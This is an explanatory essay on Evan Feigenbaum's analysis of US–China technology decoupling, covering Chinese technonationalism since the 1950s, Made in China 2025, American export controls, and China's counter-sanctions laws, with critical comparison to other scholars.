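# Evan Feigenbaum on US–China technology decoupling and rivalry over strategic industries

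## Who Evan Feigenbaum is and what the decoupling debate is about

Evan A. Feigenbaum is an American political scientist and former diplomat who studies why governments, especially China's, treat technology as a source of national power. He is vice president for studies at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington. His work bears on a dispute in US–China relations since about 2018 over how far the two countries should separate technology industries that developed together, and what each would lose by doing so. He thinks that the Chinese push for self-reliance is decades old and will persist, that American controls and Chinese substitution now leave little technology for the two sides to trade, and that the United States loses something when it treats every field of science as a security problem.

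Evan Feigenbaum told the podcast Pacific Polarity that his career "started as a very conventional China guy" (*Evan Feigenbaum*). He took a doctorate in Chinese politics at Stanford, taught at Harvard from 1997 to 2001, and then spent eight years at the State Department. According to the Carnegie Endowment's biography, *Evan A. Feigenbaum*, he worked on East Asia and the Pacific for the policy planning staff and advised Deputy Secretary Robert Zoellick on China, then became deputy assistant secretary for Central Asia (2006–07) and for South Asia (2007–09). He later held posts at the Council on Foreign Relations and the consultancy Eurasia Group. At the Paulson Institute in Chicago, he was vice chairman and co-founded MacroPolo, a digital venture on the Chinese economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) announced his present job in January 2019. His years working on Central and South Asia show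 in his later work, where he rarely discusses the United States and China for long without asking how Vietnam or Malaysia would see the matter.

His writing on technology is spread over more than twenty years and several outlets. The main pieces are:

- *China’s Techno-Warriors* (2003), a book from Stanford University Press that grew out of his dissertation. In it he asks why a military style of technology planning, which took shape in 1950–69 when China faced its worst external threats, outlived those threats.
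- *The Deep Roots and Long Branches of Chinese Technonationalism* (2017), an essay in MacroPolo, 12 August 2017.
- *In Asia, Disruptive Technonationalism Returns* (2019), an essay of 13 November 2019, a version of which ran in the Indian outlet ThePrint. This is his most general statement, since it covers all governments.
- *Assuring Taiwan’s Innovation Future* (2020), a Carnegie research paper of 29 January 2020. In another Carnegie paper, Feigenbaum and Nelson look for openings for Taiwan in the supply chains of emerging industries.
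- "What China Has Learned From the Ukraine War", an essay on sanctions in *Foreign Affairs*, February 2023, with Adam Szubin, who used to run the US Treasury's sanctions office.
- The Pacific Polarity interview. The London trade talks that it discusses place it in June 2025. It is his fullest comment on the present controls, though it consists of spoken answers and is looser than the essays.

His other well-known *Foreign Affairs* essay, *China and the World* (2016), is about China's place in international institutions and hardly covers technology. A more recent commentary, *In Its Iran War Debate, Washington Has Lost the Plot in Asia* (2026), hardly covers it either.

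### Decoupling, bifurcation, de-risking

In technology, decoupling is the process of cutting flows of goods, capital, people and knowledge between two economies. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, a Stanford project, describes it as an increasing degree of separation between two ecosystems. The process can stop at any point. One possible outcome is bifurcation, meaning two separate technology systems, each with its own suppliers, standards and users. De-risking is a more limited aim, in which a government reduces its dependence on a rival for selected sensitive goods and lets other trade continue.

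An American company that assembles its phones in China and also sells them there would be de-risking if it dropped one Chinese supplier, of memory chips for example, because officials at home worried about relying on that source in a crisis. It would buy the chips in South Korea and keep its Chinese factories and customers. Apple is roughly such a company. It depends on the contract manufacturer Foxconn, which employs at least 1.4 million workers in China, according to China Hands' *The Destabilizing Effect of Economic Decoupling* (2026).

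If the Chinese government also tells its employees to stop using the phone, and Chinese sales collapse, the company has lost a market as well as a supplier. This one firm has largely decoupled from China. There is still no bifurcation as long as its phones and those of its Chinese rivals run the same apps and follow the same wireless standards. Bifurcation happens when the Chinese phone has its own chips, operating system and standards, and a shopper in Jakarta has to choose between the two systems.

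Outsiders can't tell from the dropped memory supplier alone whether the government means to stop there or go further, and I suspect much of the confusion in the debate starts with this.

In 2018 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the internet would probably split into a Chinese-led and an American-led one. In his foreword to Bateman (2022), *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”*, he raised the same problem of vagueness, writing that most people in Washington favoured some separation and asking whether they meant cutting 15 percent of the ties or 85.

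Writers also use these terms loosely. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, calls for "selective, not total, decoupling", by which he means something close to de-risking. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) uses "derisking" to cover American controls on dual-use exports, investment in China and transfers of personal data. That programme slowed when the two governments reached a truce in 2025. These controls serve a different purpose from finding a second supplier. Buying memory chips from Korea makes an American firm less dependent on China, whereas refusing to sell China a chip leaves American dependence unchanged and is meant to slow China down or deny it something.

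### The tools, and the goods they cover

Industrial policy is the use of state money, procurement and rules to build up chosen industries. The standard Chinese example is Made in China 2025, a plan to move the country into higher-value production in fields such as robotics and pharmaceuticals. Feigenbaum called it an "archetype of industrial policy" in 2017 and pointed out that it copied a German plan, Industrie 4.0. The Chinese government has since added to it. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), a chapter by the commission that advises the US Congress on China (USCC), describes a mix of central planning, very large state funding and frequent adjustment.

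Export controls are rules that ban or require a licence for selling certain goods and knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to impose them. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the law limits the controls to genuine national security concerns, but officials have come to use them to apply economic pressure more generally, and even as bargaining chips.

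The law can reach this far partly because so much technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Feigenbaum gives the example of fast computing, which a Chinese laboratory could use for remarkable work in biomedicine but also to simulate a nuclear weapons test. He calls the worry about military use legitimate. But a fast computer is useful for nearly everything, so calling it "dual-use" does little to settle whether to sell it. Bateman points out that, under American law more generally, officials need only invoke "national security" or "the public interest" to restrict a technology, and that they have used only a small fraction of the potential of most of these powers.

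### Technonationalism

Technonationalism is the view that technology is a source of national power, so a state should build and hold key technologies itself. Many American writers use the word for something Chinese, but Feigenbaum applies it to people of any nationality. He wrote in 2019 that technonationalists, "whatever their nationality", see industry and technology as fundamental to both national security and economic competitiveness, and "take on faith" that economic policy must have a strategic purpose. He says they want both to spread technology and to hold it closely, presumably meaning that they want to spread it among firms at home and keep it from rivals abroad.

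Feigenbaum sees in many capitals a belief that "we" and not "they" must make the important things. South Korea's government wants its hydrogen standards to become the world's default by 2030, and India has a digital manufacturing target for the same year. In Washington, the Defense Department has pressed Silicon Valley on the security of chip supplies, and the training of Chinese students in advanced engineering has become a political dispute.

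New America's *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism* defines the term more narrowly, as a school of thought in American policy that assumes a contest between a Chinese and an American model of innovation and lets security override other interests. Feigenbaum's definition is broad enough to include South Korea's hydrogen plan, which New America's would exclude, and most governments that have an industrial plan. This breadth keeps readers from treating Chinese policy as an oddity. But it gives little indication of how far a given government will go, and setting a hydrogen standard is far less drastic than banning foreign chips.

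### From spinoff to spin-on

Feigenbaum uses a short history to explain why a defence ministry would care who makes the chip in a phone. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the basic new technologies came out of weapons work, such as British radar, German rocketry, and American atomic bombs and computers. The historian Walter McDougall called this "command technology". Civilian industry relied partly on the by-products, or "spinoffs". Even Silicon Valley owed much of its start to military electronics contracts or, in a line Feigenbaum borrows from the Harvard historian Peter Galison, to "plentiful sunshine and even more plentiful government money".

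A state in that position knew fairly well what to guard, because the sensitive work took place in laboratories it owned or funded.

Starting in the 1960s, the direction reversed, and commercial microelectronics and semiconductors began to drive advances in weapons. Feigenbaum calls this pattern "spin on". Hardware production and its supply chains spread across borders, and research eventually did too. In 2017, for example, Google opened an AI laboratory in Beijing to work with its laboratories in the United States, Canada and Europe.

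Feigenbaum moves quickly from here to the new technonationalists and leaves out a step. An army that buys its best components on the commercial market depends on foreigners once the factories and researchers are abroad. Those foreigners may include the rival it is arming against, and the rival can buy the same components. Guarding weapons laboratories therefore no longer protects the technology, and a government that wants control has to regulate ordinary trade, investment and university admissions, which is where the present restrictions fall. Artificial intelligence makes the problem harder because, as he notes, the same hardware and software can change industry, jobs and defence at once.

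Feigenbaum compresses the history by assigning all three changes to the 1960s, though his own example of cross-border research is from 2017. The change in technology also does not explain the timing of the political reaction. Governments lived with spin-on for decades, and by his account most were content to let commercial interests lead because they believed economic integration would make everyone richer and soften rivalry between states. That changed when the rivalry between Washington and Beijing sharpened anyway. Spin-on does explain why officials then looked for the danger in civilian industry.

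Feigenbaum thinks this reasoning has no natural stopping point, and cites a speech Vice President Mike Pence gave in October 2019. Pence said that Beijing had "smashed the barriers between civilian and military technological domains", but also that the Trump administration did not seek to decouple. Feigenbaum calls this flatly contradictory. He argues that if China turns all technology to military use, the United States should want no flows of capital, people, hardware or software that might help. This is a little too strong, because one can believe that the Chinese army has access to every civilian laboratory and still think that a cancer drug is less useful to it than an advanced chip. But that position requires ranking technologies, and Pence gave no way to do so in those two statements.

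### American restrictions, 2018–2022

The US government did its ranking piecemeal. Bateman traces the new American technonationalism to Barack Obama's second term, but the restrictions multiplied under Donald Trump. WITA's *Seizing Core Technologies* recounts how Washington limited Chinese investment in American technology, shut Chinese telecommunications companies out of the US market and tightened controls on technology sales. In 2020 the administration barred Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, from using American technology to design or produce chips. It also kept China from obtaining the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines of the Dutch firm ASML, which chipmakers need for the most advanced semiconductors. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, credits Trump's officials with pioneering this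 "choke point" approach and says that the Biden administration took it forward. It did so most forcefully in October 2022, with broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and it negotiated for the cooperation of allies that are major players in the industry, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes. Earlier policy had sought to keep the United States two generations of chips ahead of China. RealClearMarkets' *China Has Withstood the Export Restrictions That Hold the US Back* (2026) quotes the analyst Greg Allen as saying that the new policy was trying to "actively degrade China’s technological maturity below its current level".

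## Why he expects China's drive for self-reliance to last

The officials who designed the 2022 controls wanted to hold Chinese technology back, while American trade negotiators had wanted China to give up the industrial policies that foreign firms complained about. In 2017, Feigenbaum explained why he expected the negotiators to get little of what they wanted.

Feigenbaum starts from three beliefs that Chinese leaders formed in the 1950s: technology is a source of national power, foreigners are competitors, and China needs a capability of its own. He points out that these beliefs lasted while China went from being poor to much richer, shifted its priority from military to civilian technology, and had five top leaders. The beliefs therefore can't depend on any of those circumstances. He concludes that Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015, is not simply Xi Jinping's invention, and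 that foreigners will struggle to talk China out of such plans.

### From missiles to seeds

Chinese leaders first thought this way about weapons. Mao Zedong famously denied that weapons decide wars, but he set that view aside when the United States threatened to attack China. The Soviet Union later cut off supplies of key weapons and, as the investment analyst Nicholas Borst recounts in *The Economic Costs of China's Self-Reliance Drive*, withdrew thousands of technical advisers. Mao and his colleagues decided that China must never again depend on foreigners.

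Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear and missile programmes, extended this argument to industry in general. He said that a Chinese family needs seven things every day: fuel, rice, oil, salt, soy sauce, vinegar and tea. Military industry and advanced science had the same kind of need for new materials, precision instruments and heavy equipment. Without them, he argued, China would fail to build its missiles and atomic bombs and would also lack electronic components and meters for civilian use. A state that set out to make all of these for itself would be taking on most of advanced industry, and its work would not be finished once it had a bomb.

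In the spring and summer of 1961, during a famine the government had caused, a highly classified report on Japanese technology circulated among party and military leaders. The military-industrial bureaucracy was divided over where to invest. One camp wanted conventional weapons and their underlying basic technologies, and the other wanted strategic weapons and breakthroughs nearer the frontier. The report contrasted Japan's growing capability with China's continuing backwardness, and noted that Japan was about to begin a major new effort that would give more attention to the link between advanced technology and defence. By Feigenbaum's account, the report swayed the debate, and Mao backed closing the gap with Japan.

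After the reforms of 1978, the same thinking spread to civilians. The 863 Plan, named for its start in March 1986, covered seven fields, including robotics and automation. Civilians led five of its planning groups, and the weapons agency oversaw only two. Deng Xiaoping liked to tell of a European scientist who asked why such a poor country wanted a particle collider. Deng replied that nobody could call China an influential great power if it had not built its bombs and launched its satellites, and that a country that stays out of such fields because it is poor only falls further behind.

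In the last story, from 1999, Premier Zhu Rongji visited the north-eastern province of Jilin and heard complaints that American seed research was making Chinese efforts uncompetitive. He authorised 500 million yuan (about $75 million) on the spot for work on transgenic plants.

The early stories cannot settle whether China's leaders acted on a lasting belief or simply out of fear, because the country was in real danger in the 1950s and 1960s. Borst's explanation is closer to fear. He traces the drive to the Korean War trade embargo, the break with the Soviet Union and the sanctions after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and thinks the party drew the same lesson each time. The 863 Plan and the seed grant fit that explanation badly, because the plan came three years before Tiananmen and Zhu was answering a complaint about competition. Both fit much better with the paradox at the centre of Feigenbaum's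 2003 book, that methods developed under threat continued when China's surroundings were perhaps the safest since the 1840s.

A sceptic could object that Feigenbaum picked occasions on which the state decided to build. By his own account, for most of the reform era China got its technology by buying it, through joint ventures, and sometimes by reverse engineering or theft. Segal's *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance* recalls an early 1977 article in which the sinologist Ross Terrill wrote that most of the sources of Chinese self-reliance had "dried up". Segal credits Terrill with getting the trend towards integration right. China's practice of self-reliance was therefore intermittent, and Feigenbaum's cases are evidence only of its continuous wish for domestic capability.

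Parts of the Chinese government may not have shared the wish for self-reliance. Richard Suttmeier, who reviewed Feigenbaum's book in *The China Quarterly* in 2004, published work with a co-author that year on the technonationalism of Chinese policy. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) draws on that work to describe a divided state, in which the planning commission and the army leaned towards technonationalism while the commerce and foreign ministries wanted the gains from globalisation. David Lampton, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins, however, praised Feigenbaum's book for showing that China's "weaponeers" had built a system designed to overcome bureaucratic division. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a protected weapons programme can be well coordinated inside a government that otherwise is not. In that case, the commerce ministry would have needed some further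 reason to adopt the weaponeers' outlook.

China's drive for self-reliance may have begun before the 1950s. Brookings' *Unleashing new quality productive forces* describes a nineteenth-century Chinese effort to close the technology gap, which failed at about the time Japan's Meiji Restoration succeeded. If imperial officials wanted much the same thing, Communist ideology explains less of the drive than Feigenbaum suggests, but there is more reason to expect the drive to last, as he does.

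### Made in China 2025 and the plans around it

Feigenbaum identifies two changes in the decade before 2017. One is "indigenous innovation", a policy of turning foreign technologies into Chinese ones, under which the government increasingly made technology transfer a condition of doing business in China. Kennedy (2026), in *The Power of Innovation*, dates the policy to a 2006 science and technology plan. The other change is money. By 2017 China had trillions of dollars in foreign reserves, and its companies could get technology by buying the firms that owned it. ChemChina got genetically modified crops this way when it bought the Swiss company Syngenta, about eighteen years after Zhu's grant.

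Made in China 2025 named ten technologies in which China should become a leading innovator and manufacturer. Kennedy thinks it is the most infamous of the plans but not necessarily the most important. He finds a list of "strategic emerging industries" from 2009–10 more durable. Its first catalogue, in 2012, covered equipment for 3G and 4G phone networks, the 2018 version moved to 5G, and the 2023 version to 5G and beyond. The Council on Geostrategy's *Xi Jinping sticks to his guns* lists about a dozen technology campaigns since 2006, including Military-Civil Fusion, Dual Circulation and Digital China. The targets have mostly become harder even as the slogans have changed every few years.

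That makes it hard to negotiate such a policy away, because a government can stop using the name while still pursuing the goal. In 2017 Feigenbaum expected "one heck of a slog" over these policies, although he thought the Trump administration and the Europeans were right to push. The essay's forecast has held up well. Borst writes that after the foreign backlash, Chinese officials played down Made in China 2025 in public but kept pursuing its goal. The trade agreement of January 2020 unravelled after the pandemic began and China missed its targets for buying American goods. In October 2025 the party's proposal for the 2026–30 five-year plan suggested "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several industries.

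The continuity is less complete than it looks, however, because "indigenous capability" can mean quite different things. Kennedy points out that the 2006 policy aimed for China to develop some technologies within a global system, and that Made in China 2025 at first aimed to raise China's place in international production chains. He says self-reliance became an explicit goal only in the plan for 2021–25. The proposal for 2026–30 goes substantially further, devoting a whole section to self-reliance and emphasizing advances along the entire supply chain. Borst would put the change earlier, since Made in China 2025 already aimed to cut dependence on foreign suppliers of essential parts and key materials to below 30 percent. Even so, making some important things at home is a much more modest ambition than being able to make nearly all of them. Feigenbaum's third belief covers both ambitions,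 which is partly why it seems so constant.

He restated the thesis in Forbes in August 2024, after the Third Plenum, a party meeting on economic strategy. Feigenbaum (2024), in *How China Wants High-Tech To Power Its Economy To The Top*, sees a strategy with four prongs:

1. Invest at the technological frontier, partly to reduce dependence on foreign supply and protect China from coercion.
2. Apply new technology to old industries, as Chinese shipbuilders do when they use AI and computer models to shorten the time it takes to design a vessel.
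3. Export Chinese engineering standards together with Chinese equipment, so that competitors who arrive later have to fit in with them.
4. Keep making technology transfer the price of entry to the Chinese market.

Feigenbaum's 2017 essay already included the first, third and fourth prongs, with ultra-high-voltage power lines as its example of exported standards. On Kennedy's reading, the second was already part of Made in China 2025, since most of that plan was about improving manufacturing in every sector, including traditional ones. Feigenbaum suspects that the second and third prongs may matter more than the first. He thinks foreign governments, which worry mainly about AI and quantum computing, pay too little attention to ships.

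The fourth prong also shows that by self-reliance he does not mean autarky. Although foreign direct investment in China fell by about 28 percent between January and May 2024, he still thought foreign companies that could help China move up the value chain were welcome, on tougher terms. Kennedy agrees. Chinese firms still set up research centres abroad, and Chinese researchers still join international projects and standards bodies.

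### The limits he grants

Feigenbaum predicts that China will keep trying to become self-reliant, but he is much less sure that it will succeed. He expects planners to misalign incentives and misjudge risks. He also points to Japan, an "iconic practitioner" of industrial policy, whose firms faced growing challenges from Chinese and other competitors despite their enormous technological strength.

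China's planners have spent heavily on industrial policy. Kennedy cites a study he worked on that put the spending at almost $250 billion in 2019, or 1.73 percent of GDP, compared with 0.39 percent in the United States. In 2025, the International Monetary Fund estimated it at 4.0 to 5.5 percent of Chinese GDP for 2011 to 2023. A good deal of the money was wasted. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company, went bankrupt after taking tens of billions of yuan from a state bank and state funds. In Wuhan, three fraudsters promised local officials a plant that would compete with the world's best chipmakers, and Segal reports that local governments put 15.3 billion yuan into the project before it collapsed.

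Some of this is ordinary bad luck and crime, but Kennedy sees more systematic causes. Since about 2015, project choices have depended more on security and less on cost-benefit analysis. The government also favours so many industries that favoured status hardly sets priorities. Local governments protect local firms regardless of quality, so weak companies stay in business and industries build too much capacity. USCC adds that growth in the favoured industries has not made up for weakness elsewhere, and calls the result a "two-speed economy".

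Borst goes further than Feigenbaum and argues that the policy can defeat its own purpose. China wants to be less exposed to foreign pressure, but its national champions alarm foreign governments, which then shut them out. Huawei's overseas revenue fell sharply in 2019 and had not recovered by 2024. Borst also doubts whether indebted local governments can keep up this spending.

Despite the costs, Borst sees the government leaning towards ever more industrial policy, and Kennedy expects spending to grow. Segal's explanation is that Chinese leaders seem to think like venture capitalists, who expect most bets to fail, and can tolerate the waste if the country's general level of technology rises. High costs are therefore compatible with Feigenbaum's forecast that China will persist, but they are a reason to doubt that it will win.

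His remaining caveat is that state plans "aren't the whole story", because a generation of Chinese engineers and founders studied abroad, some of them in the start-up culture of Silicon Valley. Kennedy counts 1.42 million Chinese who studied science and engineering subjects abroad between 2015 and 2024, and remarks that commercial successes often happen in spite of government policy. Feigenbaum also mentioned that the political scientist Ed Steinfeld hoped joining global supply chains would change how Chinese companies behave. For a long time it seemed to change at least what they bought.

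### What American pressure changed

China's aim of self-reliance dates from the 1950s, so export controls that began in 2018 cannot have caused it. The controls may still have changed how fast the government pursued it and whether companies cooperated. Feigenbaum allowed for this in 2024, when he wrote that Xi stresses technology partly to insulate China from American pressure.

Tan and colleagues have the best evidence on the government. They collected 482,220 articles from more than 650 Chinese newspapers, published between 2005 and 2021, with "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in the title. Official newspapers carry the party-state's views, and some of them address officials and soldiers instead of the public, so the articles give an idea of the message leaders were sending through the bureaucracy. The researchers then measured how common two groups of terms were each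 month, one about technology security (such as "network security" and "data sovereignty") and one about decoupling (such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance").

Use of the security terms rose sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how American technology firms helped their government to spy abroad. They remained more common than before. Use of the decoupling terms began to rise quickly in April 2018, when the US government barred the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from buying essential American chips. Until then, only security-focused papers had paid much attention to decoupling, and only sporadically. Afterwards the general, economic and industrial papers began to discuss it too, and talk of "international cooperation" levelled off and declined.

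The obvious rival explanation is Xi himself, who took over the party at the end of 2012. Tan and colleagues find no immediate change in the papers when he did. In March 2013 Xi was still telling a science meeting to use international as well as domestic resources, and he began to speak actively about network security only in August, after the Snowden leaks had started. This supports Feigenbaum's argument in that it makes the policy look less like Xi's personal project. But something in the state's attitude clearly shifted twice, both times after news about American power, which is harder to square with his argument.

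Word counts are an imperfect measure because "chokepoint" is partly a name for what the United States did to ZTE, so newspapers would have printed it more often even if policy had not changed. The researchers therefore checked high-level party and government documents, where the same terms became more common after the same events. They also traced new institutions, such as a group on network security that Xi chaired from 2014 and a party commission on science and technology from 2023. It is still hard to say how much would have happened anyway, since the government had begun a chip programme worth more than $100 billion in 2014 and issued Made in China 2025 a year later, well before the ZTE ban. Kennedy seems about right that China already had the goal and had taken many steps towards it, and that the American measures accelerated the effort and showed planners where to concentrate.

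Companies changed their attitude to self-reliance more than the government did. In *Why Blacklisting Huawei Could Backfire* (Foreign Affairs, June 2019), Lorand Laskai argued that the United States might have done more for Chinese self-reliance by banning ZTE and Huawei than the Chinese government had managed in a decade. Chinese technology companies had never been keen on self-reliance. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent owed their value to consumer products built on Western technology. Researchers had worked for decades on a Chinese alternative to Microsoft Windows, but there was little demand for one while Windows was on sale. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2018 that doing everything oneself was a mentality "only for peasants".

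A year later Huawei was preparing a replacement for Google's Android and reportedly had up to 10,000 developers working to eliminate American software and circuitry. Its executives went to Peking University to start a research partnership for "indigenous innovation", the party's phrase. Alibaba had launched a chip business after the ZTE ban.

Laskai wrote only a month after the Huawei blacklisting, when Chinese executives had good reasons to repeat party slogans. But the companies also spent money on self-reliance. By late 2021, according to Segal, Huawei had taken stakes in more than twenty chip companies within a year and a half, and roughly 60 percent of the components in one of its advanced phones were Chinese, more than double the share in the previous model. Kennedy, writing several years later, describes many Chinese companies as "grudging partners" in self-reliance until the restrictions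 gave them a commercial reason to join in.

Two small cases suggest why official encouragement had not been enough. In 2015 Premier Li Keqiang complained that China, which makes billions of ballpoint pens, had to import the tips from Switzerland and Japan. The government gave producers over $20 million, and in 2017 a state-owned steelmaker announced that it had mastered the process. Kennedy reports that imports were still growing in 2023 and that most Chinese firms in the supply chain were still using them. China could still buy pen tips abroad, but American controls cut it off from microchips for space. Laskai notes that after nearly a decade of work, China made all the microchips it needed for its advanced satellites. The comparison is imperfect because the state cares far more about satellites than about pens, but it fits Laskai's view that domestic development takes hold only when foreign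 options run out.

The companies felt pressure from the Chinese government as well as from the United States, and part of their new enthusiasm was obedience. Segal describes how Chinese regulators, during the crackdown on internet companies that was under way in 2021, pushed them away from shopping and games and towards chips and AI. The *People's Daily* had already told them to stop fussing over "some cabbages and a few pounds of fruit".

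If the United States lifted its controls, China would presumably still aim for self-reliance, as it has since the 1950s. The pace might slow a little, although Kennedy thinks Chinese planners now assume they cannot count on any important foreign technology. Companies would be the most likely to go back to American suppliers, since they preferred them in the first place, but a purchasing manager who lived through 2019 would probably keep a Chinese supplier as well.

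## How American controls and Chinese substitution feed each other

Feigenbaum thinks the two policies reinforce each other because officials in both capitals have come to reason alike. He took Mike Pence's 2019 speech to imply that a rival who turns all technology to military use should get none of it. By the same logic, a Chinese official who believes the US government regards every technology as a weapon should consider no American supplier safe and replace them all. Officials on each side can then cite the other's policy as evidence for their own view.

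In his 2019 essay, Feigenbaum asks six questions about technology (what, who, why, where, when and how) and finds that the two governments give much the same answers. Officials in many capitals, including Washington, name AI, 5G, quantum computing, new materials, special metals and biotechnology as the technologies that will matter. Both governments want their own people to make these things because they consider relying on a rival unsafe. The Chinese government wants production at home, and the American government wants to reorganise its supply chains. Chinese planners aimed to lead in AI by 2030, and the US Air Force had technological goals for the same year. Governments also try to spread their own technical standards and avoid depending on a rival's, which is why American officials tried to prevent exports of Huawei's 5G equipment.

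The American and Chinese answers differ more on where production should be located. An American official who wants a supply chain out of China may be content if the factory moves to Vietnam. A Chinese planner who fears American pressure gains much less from a factory in Vietnam, because the US government can pressure Vietnam too. American technonationalism therefore leaves more room for foreign suppliers than China's does, at least in principle.

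### A reluctant stakeholder

How alarming this looks depends partly on what China wants from the rest of the world. The first Trump administration's strategy documents described China as the main champion of alternative rules and institutions. Feigenbaum (2018), in *Reluctant Stakeholder*, responded that China is "a revisionist power but not a revolutionary one". The title refers to a 2005 speech in which Robert Zoellick, then his boss, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system.

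Feigenbaum compares today's China with Mao's, which in the 1960s opposed nearly every international institution and promoted revolutions abroad. Today's China has joined most of those institutions and presses for changes from inside. When it launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, it remained the third-largest shareholder in the rival Asian Development Bank, and the two banks went on to finance projects together. In his 2016 essay, Feigenbaum called this "portfolio diversification". China adds new memberships to its old ones so that it has alternatives if the old institutions work against it, and more leverage when it asks them to reform.

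The idea applies reasonably well to technology. On this view, a domestic chip industry is insurance, and China will keep buying abroad whatever it safely can. If China instead wanted to replace the whole order, every foreign purchase would be a stopgap, and American officials would have little reason to leave any trade open.

Sullivan's (2026) *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Tech High Ground*, is closer to the alarmed view. He thinks that Chinese leaders want the rest of the world to depend on China while China depends on nobody, and that they are exporting "an operating system for authoritarianism".

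China's behaviour so far does not show whether it is a reluctant stakeholder or a revolutionary without the means, because either would do many of the same things. In finance, for example, China has its own cross-border payment system, but in March 2022 it had 1,304 participating institutions, about a tenth as many as SWIFT, the messaging network that most of the world's banks use. In *What China Has Learned From the Ukraine War*, Feigenbaum and Szubin (2023) attribute China's restraint in finance largely to its limited capabilities. They doubt that advanced economies would ever entrust their money flows to a Chinese platform.

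### Two overlapping circles

In June 2025 Feigenbaum told Pacific Polarity to imagine a Venn diagram of the American impulse to control technology and the Chinese impulse to indigenize it. The overlap should hold the technology and knowledge that China wants and the United States is prepared to give, but he thinks there is "not much left" there.

The picture is easier to follow if the circles are defined slightly differently. One contains everything the US government lets American companies sell to China, and the other contains everything Chinese buyers still want from those companies. American controls shrink the first circle, and Chinese substitution shrinks the second.

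Suppose a Chinese chipmaker uses five kinds of American machine, and the US government bans the sale of the two most advanced. The chipmaker can no longer be sure of getting the other three, so it pays a Chinese firm to develop replacements. When these are good enough, it stops buying the three American machines that were still legal, and so no longer buys any of the five. American officials notice that China now has a capable toolmaker and begin to worry about the parts that toolmaker imports.

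The range of goods that Americans will sell and the Chinese still need is shrinking, because Americans withhold the most advanced goods and the Chinese can now do without the simpler ones. This process depends on suspicion spreading from banned goods to permitted ones, and on Chinese suppliers being able to provide adequate substitutes. In some industries, no Chinese supplier can do so yet.

### The copied tools

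The Chinese government has also copied the American instruments. It used to punish other countries quietly and deny it. After the dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, Norway's salmon exports to China collapsed. In 2017, after the South Korean company Lotte became involved in deploying an American missile defence system, China closed 90 Lotte supermarkets, citing fire safety. Officials could tighten or ease such measures without explanation and still condemn sanctions in public.

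From 2020 the government began to write its powers down. Feigenbaum and Szubin match most of the new measures with Western originals:

| Western tool | Chinese version | Year |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department's Entity List | Unreliable Entity List, which restricts named companies' access to Chinese goods and investment | 2020 |
| US sanctions on Chinese officials | Asset freezes and visa bans on American, British, Canadian and EU officials | 2020 |
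| US rules that reach into third countries | Hong Kong security law, which covers some conduct outside China | 2020 |
| Canadian and EU blocking laws | Anti-foreign sanctions law, which forbids carrying out foreign sanctions in China | 2021 |

They concluded in 2023 that China's economic arsenal was complete, though it used the new laws cautiously for fear of scaring off Western business.

Feigenbaum's favourite example, Article 29 of Hong Kong's National Security Law, is narrower in the English text that the Hong Kong government published than he describes. He told Pacific Polarity that the article makes it an offence to implement foreign sanctions, so a company cannot obey American and Chinese law at once. Under the article's fourth item, a person commits a crime by asking a foreign country to impose sanctions on Hong Kong or China, conspiring with one to do so, or taking its instructions,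 money or other support to do so. The item does not mention carrying out sanctions that a foreign government has already imposed. The penalty is three to ten years in prison, or up to life in grave cases.

The word "instructions" still worried international banks in Hong Kong, since a legal duty to freeze an account resembles an instruction. In *Liability for Imposing Sanctions under Hong Kong's National Security Law*, Chen and Young (2021) argue that a bank commits no offence merely by complying. They point out that the law lists "imposing sanctions" alongside "blockade" and "other hostile activities", which are acts of states and international organisations, whereas a bank only helps to implement a sanction. Chen sits on a committee of China's national legislature that deals with Hong Kong's Basic Law, so this reading is hardly hostile to Beijing. But it is the argument of two law professors,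 and a cautious bank might want a court ruling.

Feigenbaum probably had the wrong law in mind. His essay with Szubin attributes the ban on implementing foreign sanctions to the mainland law of June 2021, and mentions the Hong Kong law only for its penalties and its reach abroad. But the conflict he described is real and has since intensified. On 2 May 2026 China's commerce ministry issued an order against American sanctions related to Iranian oil, apparently its first formal blocking order, according to Conventus Law (2026).

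The Chinese government had already issued two decrees in April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds few new legal ideas in them and describes them mainly as extending the tools built since 2020. One matters a good deal for technology because, as Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) explains, it lets officials investigate foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones and respond with trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions.

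An American toolmaker that stops deliveries because of a new export control seems to fit that description. The decree is presumably meant to keep supplies coming, but a company that might be punished for halting deliveries could decide it is safer not to take on the business at all.

### Who misjudged whose leverage

Economic leverage is the ability to hurt another country by withholding something it cannot quickly replace. When a Pacific Polarity host suggested to Feigenbaum that American governments had repeatedly underestimated China's leverage, he replied that their larger mistake was overestimating their own. In his view, Donald Trump's officials assumed that Chinese leaders, like them, wanted to "wheel and deal", and overlooked how much China had prepared since Trump's first term.

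China's obvious source of leverage is rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Feigenbaum adds printed circuit boards, which hold electronic components. He calls China "completely dominant" in them and says buyers would need a while to adapt if it cut them off. Some of this leverage works only once, because customers then look for other suppliers. He expects the mineral problem to ease as the United States, Australia and others reduce their dependence, but not every dependence will ease. American chips also lose their value as leverage as Chinese companies learn to do without them.

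His distinction between the two mistakes is hard to test because leverage is always relative. For example, an official who expected tariffs to force China to concede before Chinese retaliation hurt American factories made both mistakes.

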